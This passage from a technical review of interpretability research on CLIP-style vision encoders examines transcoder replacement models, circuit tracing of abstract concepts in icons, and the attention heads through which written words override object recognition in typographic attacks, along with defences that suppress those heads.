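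In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this design for language models. They reconstruct the MLP output of layer $j$ from the features $z_i$ of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}W_{\text{dec}}^{\,i\to j}z_i .$$

If three successive MLPs all strengthen the representation of "fire", ordinary transcoders may need a chain of three features. A cross-layer transcoder can use one, which makes circuits much smaller.

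Replacing every MLP with its transcoder gives another kind of replacement model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add back the reconstruction errors and fix the attention patterns, so the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They warn that the two models may still reach that output by different mechanisms. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends to a given position.

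It is uncertain how much transcoder features improve on the MLP's own units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines six transcoders for Gemma 3, a family of Google models that accept text and images. It measures how closely each transcoder's response to small changes in its input matches the real MLP's. In late layers, the transcoders did somewhat worse than the MLP's units, and features that nearly duplicate a single unit accounted for almost all of the agreement. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for CLIP.

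### Replacing CLIP's MLPs

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 on three sets of images. In the version described here, 128 features per layer are active on each token. Across all versions, the transcoders explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the fit was best in the first and last layers (at least 96%) and worst around layers 7 to 9 (about 86%). The transcoders generally fit ViT-B/16 better, perhaps because its smaller patches leave less information in each token.

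They then put the transcoders into the encoder and measured zero-shot accuracy. The layers run from 0 to 11:

| Encoder and images | Original | Layers 7–11 replaced | All layers replaced | All layers, class token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| ViT-B/32, COCO | 43.1% | 43.1% | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 68.9% | 80.9% |
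| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16, COCO | 43.6% | 43.6% | 42.1% | 43.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 84.3% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 84.0% |

Replacing the last five MLPs with transcoders lowered performance by less than half a point, but replacing all twelve lowered it by up to 11.5 points. Each transcoder was trained on the original encoder's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier transcoders have distorted, so errors build up. Most of the drop comes from the patch tokens in the early layers.

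In the last column, the transcoders nearly preserve the original accuracy, but the class token may be an easy case. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found on ImageNet that replacing the MLPs' direct contributions with constants reduces accuracy only slightly. If a constant does almost as well as the real MLP, near-original accuracy is weak evidence that the transcoder has learned what the MLP does. Replacing the class token's MLP outputs with their averages would be a useful control.

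Replacing MLPs can also change the encoder's predictions without lowering its accuracy. With all the class token's MLPs replaced in ViT-B/32, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was almost unchanged, but the encoder chose a different class for 10.4% of the images. Replacing the patch tokens' MLPs in every layer changed 35.2% of the choices, while replacing them in only the last two layers changed 2.5%. In one version, replacing the patch tokens' MLPs from layer 8 onward even raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.5%, though this does not make the encoder a closer copy of CLIP.

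Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained ordinary transcoders, which did about as well as the cross-layer ones and slightly better when replacing every layer for all tokens. They preferred the cross-layer version because it shows how much each earlier layer contributes to a later MLP's output.

### What the last MLP's output is made of

For each source layer $i$ and target layer $j$, let $c_{i\to j}$ be the part of the reconstruction that comes from the features of layer $i$. The contribution score is

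$$C_{i\to j}=\text{average of}\ \frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot\hat y_j}{\lVert\hat y_j\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose two layers contribute (3, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (4, 0). Their scores are 12/16 and 4/16, or 75% and 25%. The scores for a target layer add up to 1, and a layer whose contribution points against the total gets a negative score.

For patch tokens, most of the credit for an MLP's output went to features in the same layer. For the class token, the credit was spread across all the layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the target layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the class token gathers meaning from many layers.

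The early layers' credit may have a less interesting explanation. The reconstruction formula has no constant term, so features have to supply whatever part of the MLP's output is the same for every image. The class token's early features are well suited to this because the class token starts as the same learned vector in every image, while patch tokens differ between images from the first layer on. Subtracting the average output before computing the scores would show how much of the early layers' credit varies with the image.

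To test the scores, the researchers ranked the 12 source layers for each image, changed the reconstruction of the last MLP's output, and put it back into ViT-B/32. These are the results for the class token:

| Images | All 12 sources | Top source removed | Only top 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
| COCO | 43.3% | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.5% | 74.9% | 80.5% |

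The ranking clearly picks out something important on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-100, removing the eight weakest sources did nearly as much harm as removing the strongest, especially when the researchers ranked sources over all tokens (60.0% compared with 59.7%). The test also leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, including the late attention heads, so it supports the claim that features from four layers are often enough to rebuild the last MLP's output, but not that they are enough to build the image vector. Keeping four random sources would show how demanding the test is.

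Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the order of the steps. Suppose layer 3 detects a burning face and layer 8 uses that result to write "anger". A cross-layer transcoder might have a feature in layer 3 that writes "anger" straight into the output of layer 8. The reconstruction would be perfect, but it would omit the second step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a small network whose true circuit is known, and argues that common sparsity penalties encourage it. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary. In the CLIP transcoders that keep the top 128 features, an active feature can write to any number of later layers and still count as one feature, so the same incentive exists. The problem may not be universal, since most of the patch tokens' credit stayed in the target layer.

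### Icons for words without pictures

Captions contain far more concrete words than abstract ones, yet CLIP recognises many abstract concepts. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues suggest that CLIP does this through concrete cues, as people do when they take a burning face to mean "angry". Linguists call this metonymy, in which one thing stands for another that belongs to the same situation.

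The researchers used a database that rates how concrete words are and how easily people can picture them. They kept 1,355 words that are fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which brings test tubes to mind. "Dog" is too concrete, and "truth" is too hard to picture. They then collected 269,610 icons, about 200 per word, and set aside ten per word for tracing circuits. Icons have little background, so their contents are easier to list.

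A language model, GPT-5-nano, listed ten visual cues in each icon and sorted them into four types: perceptual features (colours and shapes), objects, abstract ideas and written text. People who checked a sample rated how well the icons fitted their words at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for random pairings. They found that, on average, fewer than one of the ten cues was missing from an icon.

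Ding and colleagues used an open reproduction of CLIP's ViT-B/32 that ranked the right word first for 74.3% of the icons. For each layer, they trained an ordinary transcoder with 49,152 features on ImageNet photographs. Replacing all 12 MLPs with these transcoders lowered accuracy only to 72.9%, a much smaller loss than Chatzoudis and colleagues saw on any of their image sets for ViT-B/32. The two studies used different encoders and images, but Ding and colleagues also used 1,024 active features per layer, while Chatzoudis and colleagues used 128.

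The number of features the transcoder may use is a serious limitation. An MLP in ViT-B/32 has 3,072 units and outputs 768 numbers. The transcoder may use a third as many features as the MLP has units, which is more than the output has dimensions. With so many features, it can reproduce almost any output even if the individual features mean little. The good accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence that the transcoder as a whole can replace the MLP than that any single feature is meaningful.

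### MassFlow

As in the cross-layer attribution of Rajaram and colleagues, an edge's weight is an activation times a gradient. From feature $s$ to feature $t$, or to the score of a word, it is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\cdot\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

Ding and colleagues average activations over the patches and trace a separate circuit for each icon, starting from the score of the right word.

To measure how important a node is, they drop the negative edges and send credit backward. The word's score starts with a credit of 1. Each node divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to their edge weights, and the credit that a node receives is its MassFlow. Consider a circuit with two early features, "red" and "jagged outline", and a later one, "fire":

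| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fire → score for "angry" | 3 |
| Red → score for "angry" | 1 |
| Red → fire | 4 |
| Jagged outline → fire | 2 |

"Fire" supplies three quarters of the score, so its MassFlow is 0.75. "Red" gets 0.25 directly and two thirds of the 0.75 from "fire", for a total of 0.75. "Jagged outline" gets the remaining 0.25 from "fire". The early layer therefore has a total of 1.00 and the later layer 0.75, although the later layer provides most of the score's immediate input. The two totals add up to 1.75 because the credit for "fire" counts again when it reaches the features behind it. A layer's total is the share of the credit that passes through that layer at some point, so the totals of different layers can overlap.

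If the icon also contained a smile with an edge of −2 to "angry", the score would drop from 4 to 2, but every MassFlow value would stay the same. MassFlow therefore can't show how the encoder rules out other words.

In CLIP, MassFlow was highest in layers 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 and fell sharply after layer 6. Circuits had 162 features on average. Perceptual features had the largest share in every layer, but the shares of features for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth.

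### The kinds of path

A path is a route from the input to the word's score through at least one feature. For 2,308 of the 3,000 traced icons, Ding and colleagues found paths that met their threshold. A typical path had about four features. They grouped the paths by the types of their features. Colour and shape features dominate throughout one common kind of path, while object features remain important throughout another. Icons with written words also have paths that shift from shape features to text features.

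The researchers used 20 groups for each set of icons, but no statistical criterion clearly favoured that number, so there are probably no sharp boundaries between the kinds of path. They also checked whether the features on a path get steadily closer in meaning to the target word. Some paths follow this pattern, but others are closest early on, or start close, move away and come back, so the progression "red, then fire, then angry" is not the general rule.

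The labels on these features depend heavily on the icons. To name a feature, the researchers correlate its activation with the listed cues across icons of the same word, then discard cues that are missing from the icon at hand. A feature in a circuit for "angry" can therefore only be named after a cue that GPT-5-nano listed for "angry" icons. A feature that responds to high contrast may be labeled "fire" if burning faces have high contrast.

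### Do the cues relate to the words?

To check the links between cues and words, Ding and colleagues showed people 300 cues with a high MassFlow. They mixed in 75 controls that paired a cue with the wrong word. Three people judged each link, and these are the shares among the real links on which a majority agreed:

| How the cue relates to the word | Share |
|---|---|
| Part of the same thing, event or situation (metonymy) | 45.6% |
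| Names the word directly, or a type of it | 21.3% |
| Stands for it by convention or comparison | 7.7% |
| Any of these specific relations | 74.6% |

Only 22.9% of the controls had a specific relation. The 74.6% total includes cues that just name the word, so the figure for metonymy is 45.6%.

The control is also rather weak. Designers put flames in an icon for anger because flames suggest anger, so most things visible in such an icon will relate to the word, whether or not CLIP uses them. Pairing the word with low-MassFlow cues visible in the same icon would test whether the circuit selects the relevant cues.

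To test whether the cues come from simple word statistics, the researchers compared each cue's MassFlow with how strongly the cue and the target word occur together in the captions of the encoder's training data. The average rank correlation was only about 0.07, and few or none of the individual correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers conclude that the circuits aren't a direct product of co-occurrence in captions.

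But CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions, not from captions alone. It can learn to connect flames with "angry" from a burning face captioned "angry emoji", even if the word "fire" never appears. Counting how often flames appear in pictures whose captions contain "angry" would be a better test. Much of the MassFlow also belongs to colours and shapes that occur in icons of every kind, which would weaken the correlation even if captions fully explained the objects.

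### Noise and recovery

To test whether CLIP depends on these features, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of the features on the strongest paths. When they disturbed features that carried half of the MassFlow at the second-highest noise level, the probability of the right word fell by a factor of more than seven. At the highest level, the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) rose by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how many features they disturbed. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by at most 0.006.

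This is the best evidence that the circuits matter, but random features are as weak a control as random units were for Kwon and colleagues. About 95% of all features are inactive on a given icon, so a random set is mostly inactive, while every feature in the circuit is active.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the circuit and disabled all other features. The word's score stayed near the level of an encoder with all features disabled, so the circuit by itself has almost no faithfulness. They then restored the other features, starting with the most active. The score reached 50% of its original value with 3% of them restored, and 98% with 4% restored. When they used a random circuit instead, the score didn't recover no matter how many other features they restored.

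Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement. Whether the complement is small depends on what the 4% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all 589,824 features in the 12 layers, it amounts to about 23,600 features, compared with 162 in an average circuit. Only about 29,500 features are active on an icon, so restoring the top 4% would bring back roughly four fifths of them. The experiment would then still show that a small set of features is necessary, but not that a small set is nearly sufficient.

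These findings all concern icons, which follow conventions people invented to be understood at a glance. A photograph of an angry person usually contains no fire, so CLIP may rely on the face or posture instead. The researchers also acknowledge that their circuits may not be the only mechanism behind these predictions.

### Early features and late heads

MassFlow peaks in the early and middle layers, whereas direct effects peak in the last four attention layers. Both findings can be true because the two metrics measure different things.

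Take the small circuit for "angry" again, and suppose all its features are on patch tokens. One head in layer 10 copies "fire" and "red" to the class token, where they add 3 and 1 to the score:

| Part of the network | Direct effect on the score | MassFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Red (early) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Jagged outline (early) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fire (middle) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Head in layer 10 | 4 | Not a node |

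The head accounts for the whole score when measured by direct effect, since removing its contribution takes the score from 4 to 0. MassFlow doesn't list the head as a node, because only transcoder features are nodes and attention is at most part of an edge. Switching off "red" lowers "fire" from 6 to 2, which cuts fire's contribution from 3 to 1. Red's own contribution also disappears, so the score falls to 1. Both descriptions are correct, because direct effects identify the last step before the output, while MassFlow traces credit back through the features that made that step possible.

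The contribution scores of Chatzoudis and colleagues measure something else again:

| Measure | What gets the credit | Where it is high in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | The last component to write to the image vector | Last four attention layers |
| Second-order effect | MLP units whose output one later head passes on | Layers 8–10 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 |
| Contribution score | Features that rebuild one MLP's output | Same layer for patches, many layers for the class token |
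| MassFlow | Every feature on a positive path to the score | Layers 0–1 and 4–5 |

The second row is harder to reconcile with the last row. A unit in layer 9 with a large second-order effect should correspond to a feature with a strong edge to the score, so MassFlow should also be high in the late layers, but it drops after layer 6. The studies used different versions of ViT-B/32, and one used photographs while the other used icons, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

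The starting point probably matters more. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced effects with their averages, so only differences between images counted. MassFlow counts a feature's whole activation and starts from the score of one word, without subtracting the scores of the others. A feature for black outlines on a white background is active in most icons and may raise the scores of "angry" and "merry" equally. MassFlow would credit it in both circuits even though it doesn't help CLIP tell the two words apart. Early features are more often general in this way. Ding and colleagues found the same broad profile in DINOv2, which was trained without captions, using two different substitutes for the word's score. This suggests the profile has little to do with how CLIP learns abstract words from captions. Starting from the difference between the right word's score and the average score, as Kim and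 colleagues did, would show whether the early peak remains.

The study also leaves a gap in its account of attention. Its simplified edge formula has no term for attention heads, and the study refers to the earlier work on language models for paths through attention. Even a graph that included those paths would take the attention weights as given, so it would not explain why a late head attends to the flames in an icon, or whether the "fire" feature itself causes the head to do so.

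### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies transcoders to the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which passes a picture through a SigLIP encoder and feeds the result to a language model. Yang, Xiong and colleagues found features that combine visual and verbal meaning only from about layer 20 of the language model's 34. When they suppressed the features for Mars on a picture of that planet and activated those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This adds causal evidence that a language model continues to use visual features after the encoder has finished. But the transcoders cover only the language model. For SigLIP, the researchers computed maps of where the last layers attend, which they report sometimes miss the relevant region. Their circuits therefore begin with 256 finished image tokens and don't show how the encoder recognised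 Mars.

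## How the encoder reads text in images

CLIP often labels a picture with the word written in it instead of the object it shows. Researchers call a picture that exploits this a typographic attack. They can add a wrong word to a photograph without changing the object, then test which parts of the encoder they have to switch off to restore the right answer. This experiment is convenient, so reading is the late-layer function with the most causal evidence.

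### Words that override objects

Goh and colleagues tested typographic attacks in 2021 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The model classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when "trash" was written on them, and 36.4% as piggy banks when "$$$" was written on them. In one picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

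The proposed explanation for the errors is multimodal units, such as one for yellow that also fires for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". OpenAI's announcement of the research describes a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to "$$$". Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the "dog" class a score of 5, and the finance unit adds twice its activation to the score for "piggy bank". If dollar signs raise the unit's activation from 0 to 4, "piggy bank" scores 8 and becomes the prediction, even though the photograph shows no piggy bank. "Trash" may have worked better because it almost names its class, while dollar signs only suggest theirs.

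This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the images, not the units. Rajaram and colleagues later reversed such errors on traffic lights by pruning units. In vision transformers, researchers have also found the attention heads that pass information about the text to the class token.

### When the writing arrives

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five OpenCLIP vision transformers ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Then they trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word.

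The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, and MLPs tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information. The MLPs may instead store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

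### Heads that attend to writing

Gandelsman and colleagues had already found a head in ViT-L/14 whose best descriptions all concerned letters. To search a whole encoder, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention falls on writing. They used 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom, so they knew which patches contained it. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$T_{\ell,h}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}\alpha_{i,\ell,h}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{i,\ell,h}(x)},$$

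where $\alpha_{i,\ell,h}(x)$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to patch $i$ of image $x$. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the class token itself, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches. That image adds 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, to the score. A head with shares of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 gets the same 0.75, although it gives the text only a tenth as much attention.

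In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after these layers.

The researchers then went down the ranking and zeroed each head's contribution to the class token. They added a head to the circuit if removing it improved accuracy on the images with misleading words, and skipped it otherwise. The search stopped after ten skips in a row, or when the next removal would have lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a full percentage point. Unlike the mean-ablation of direct effects, these ablations take place in the running network, so they can affect what later layers compute.

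The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 before and after the ablation. The last column gives results for a simple alternative, in which text-detection software finds and blurs the writing before the unmodified encoder processes the image.

| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary images | Misleading words | Misleading words, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
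| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

Removing these heads restored between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words. Blurring restored more in every model. The gap between the two roughly measures how much the writing still influences the model after the ablation. It ranges from under 2 points in ViT-B to almost 11 in ViT-g.

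Hufe and colleagues report that the circuits contain 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads. They calculated the total by assuming 12 heads per layer, which is right only for ViT-B. The larger models have 16 per layer, so the true range is about 3.4% to 7.6%.

The researchers had used images with printed overlays to select the heads, but the ablation also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of pictures with words on sticky notes. Written labels also lowered the accuracy of a version of ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions, from 84.1% to 62.1% on a melanoma data set. Removing heads selected on other lesion images raised it to 81.4%.

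For ViT-L, the study also tested an earlier defence called Defense-Prefix, which trains one extra token for the text encoder's prompts. It raised accuracy on one sticky-note set from 50.6% to 82.8%, compared with 60.6% for the head ablation, but did worse than the ablation on the other two. Because this defence doesn't change the image encoder, the image vector must still contain much information about the object even when CLIP labels the image with the written word.

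### Turning the heads up and down

The head with the highest score in ViT-B is head 5 in layer 6. It seems to use the class token as a default target for its attention. When an image has no writing, the head attends more to the class token and so collects less information from the patches. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the head's attention to the patches formed two clusters, and the higher one contained images that already had watermarks and copyright tags.

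Hufe and colleagues used this behaviour for a more precise test. In the selected heads, they fixed the class token's share at a value $s$ and rescaled the patches' shares so that everything still summed to 1:

$$\alpha'_i=(1-s)\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j}.$$

For example, a head might give 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to a patch with text and 0.2 to another patch. Raising the class token's share to $s=0.8$ reduces the text patch's share to 0.15 and the other patch's to 0.05. The text patch still gets three times as much attention as the other patch, but only a quarter of what it got before.

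Raising $s$ made the written word less likely as an answer and the pictured object more likely, and lowering $s$ did the opposite. For the study's example image of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of "firearm" was 3.2% at the lowest $s$ and 75.4% at the highest. This is the best evidence that the heads carry the misleading word, because the effect is gradual and works in both directions.

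### Finding the heads without labels

A head can attend to a patch with writing but extract information other than the text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore studied what the heads output. They trained sparse transcoders on the attention layers in the last fifth of five OpenCLIP models of the same sizes. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to one head, and a shared decoder predicts what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream.

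Their Clarity Score for a feature is the average cosine similarity between the image vectors of all pairs of images that activate it most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images are alike, while a feature for writing scores low because it activates on product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little else in common. The researchers average the scores of each head's features and select the heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean of their layer. This method needs no class labels or images with added text.

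Their other measure, the normalised Text Attribution Score, does require added text, and the researchers set its threshold on a small sample of such pictures. Suppose token $j$ would contribute $g_j$ to a feature if it had all of the head's attention. The head actually collects $b=\sum_j\alpha_j g_j$, and slightly raising its preference for token $j$ changes $b$ at the rate

$$\alpha_j\,(g_j-b).$$

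The score is the average of the positive values over the patches with text, divided by the sum of that average and the same average over all other patches. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text and a patch with a dog, which would contribute 4 and 0 respectively. Then $b$ is 2, the rates are 1 and −1, and the score is 1. If the patches would contribute 0 and 4 instead, the score is 0. The attention score of Hufe and colleagues would be 0.5 in both cases.

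Liu and colleagues then suppressed the selected heads by setting $s=1$, so that the class token received nothing from the patches through them. These are average accuracies over the five models. "Edited" is a set of ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image generator added neon signs, billboards and other writing, and the last three columns are the sticky-note sets:

| Heads suppressed | Ordinary images | Edited | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
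|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 57.7% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Method of Hufe and colleagues, rerun | 81.3% | 71.4% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 75.3% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4% | 74.8% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The new scores are far above the original study's figures only on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 pictures. The original figures for the sticky-note sets average 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2%. The new scores appear to have a wide lead over the rerun, but the rerun used less data than the original study.

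Suppressing heads by Clarity Score lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than a point in four models, but by 3.3 points in ViT-bigG. The gated version reduces this loss to 0.4 points. It suppresses a selected head only when the vector that the head adds to the class token is unusually long compared with its length on photographs that contain no text.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many heads they suppressed in each CLIP model. If the scores within a layer roughly follow a bell curve, about one head in six, or two to three of a layer's 16, scores more than a standard deviation below the mean.

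The study has a better control than most circuit studies. For each model, the researchers suppressed 20 random sets of heads, equal in number to the selected ones and from the same late layers. The average change in accuracy on images with misleading text ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models, compared with gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points for the heads chosen by Clarity Score. Suppressing the random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.9 to 11.6 points. In ViT-bigG, however, the best random set raised accuracy on images with misleading text by 12.6 points, almost as much as the selected heads' 12.8.

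To check the rankings, the researchers suppressed one head at a time and compared the effect with that head's score. For the Clarity Score, the rank correlation was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. For the Text Attribution Score, it was 0.57 and 0.35, respectively. A similar measure that used no sparse features did slightly better, with 0.65 and 0.40. Sparse features therefore seem useful here mainly because the Clarity Score needs a set of images for each feature.

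The Clarity Score is also less reliable when images contain text. When the researchers overlaid the scoring images with words from a set of five, its correlation in ViT-B/16 fell from 0.61 to 0.17, though on a smaller collection of images. CLIP gives similar vectors to images with the same word on them, so a feature for writing looked as coherent as a feature for cats. When the researchers compared the same images using vectors from DINOv2, which was trained without captions, the correlation rose back to 0.59.

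### From strokes to words

The heads carry information about writing to the class token, but earlier parts of the encoder must first recognise the writing. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* provides some evidence about this step. Ding and colleagues traced 1,000 icons without the target word, 1,000 that consist mainly of the written word, and 1,000 that combine the word with a drawing.

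For icons of written words, the researchers found a clearly separate group of paths that begin with colours and shapes and end with text features. One path to the word "bang" starts with features labelled "black" and "stroke", continues through "cartoon" and "bright", and reaches "font" just before the word's score.

The labelling method may make these paths look more separate than they are, because it names features only after cues in the icon, and an icon of a written word contains little except text. But DINOv2's text-dominated paths were much weaker on the same icons, which suggests that learning from captions strengthens the route from shapes to text.

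DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the comparison isn't exact. Ding and colleagues replaced a word's text vector with either the average image vector of the word's icons or a sum of relevant features. Only about 1.4% of the icons consist mainly of the written word, so reading the word probably increases similarity to the average icon vector much less than it increases similarity to CLIP's text vector. Their noise experiments disturbed the strongest paths of every kind, as ranked by MassFlow, so they don't test the text route separately.

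### Is it one circuit, and does it only read?

If these heads carry writing in general, removing them should also make CLIP worse at reading words that people want it to read. Hufe and colleagues tested this on IIIT5K, a benchmark of word images, by letting CLIP choose the right word from a short list:

| Model | Before | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% |
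| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Ordinary reading evidently depends on many of the same heads as the errors. An encoder without them is poorly suited to reading street signs or recognising a brand whose logo is its name. However, the three largest models kept 73% to 81% of their accuracy, so other heads must carry information about text too. The selection method makes this likely, because it stops before ordinary accuracy falls by a point and so can fail to select a head that carries information about both text and objects. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the loss of reading ability.

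Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 hardly changed, which suggests that the heads contribute little to recognising common objects. They may matter more for other images, since in ViT-L the ablation lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on a set of aircraft types and by 1.2 points on a set of dishes. Aircraft often carry written markings, so some of the aircraft drop may come from the encoder's reduced ability to read text.

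Liu and colleagues also replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The Text Attribution Score ranked the heads much as it had with real words, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. The score therefore finds heads that respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it is readable. CLIP's wrong answer depends on which word was added, so the heads must also pass on the word's identity, but the score doesn't measure this.

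In ViT-B/16, replacing the text with a blank or solid border produced a ranking that predicted the heads' effects almost as well as the ranking from real words (correlations of 0.55 and 0.57). Some of ViT-B/16's "text heads" may therefore attend to the edges of pictures rather than to text. In ViT-H/14, the correlation for such borders was at most 0.175, so its heads are more specific to writing.

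The two studies also located the heads in partly different places. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6, which is outside the last fifth of the network that Liu and colleagues searched. Both interventions still worked well on that model. Perhaps heads in several layers carry information about the writing to the class token, and suppressing enough of them works regardless of layer. If so, each study found one set of heads that matters, and other sets may exist.

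The main result holds for all five model sizes, though all five models come from the OpenCLIP family. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3. Liu and colleagues zeroed the output of selected heads in its SigLIP encoder and asked the 12-billion-parameter version multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7%, while zeroing random heads from the same layers gave 51.8%. Gemma's language model receives the patch tokens directly, so the text can influence the answer without passing through a class token. Hufe and colleagues expect the same problem with their own defence, which keeps the text out of the class token but leaves it in the patch tokens.
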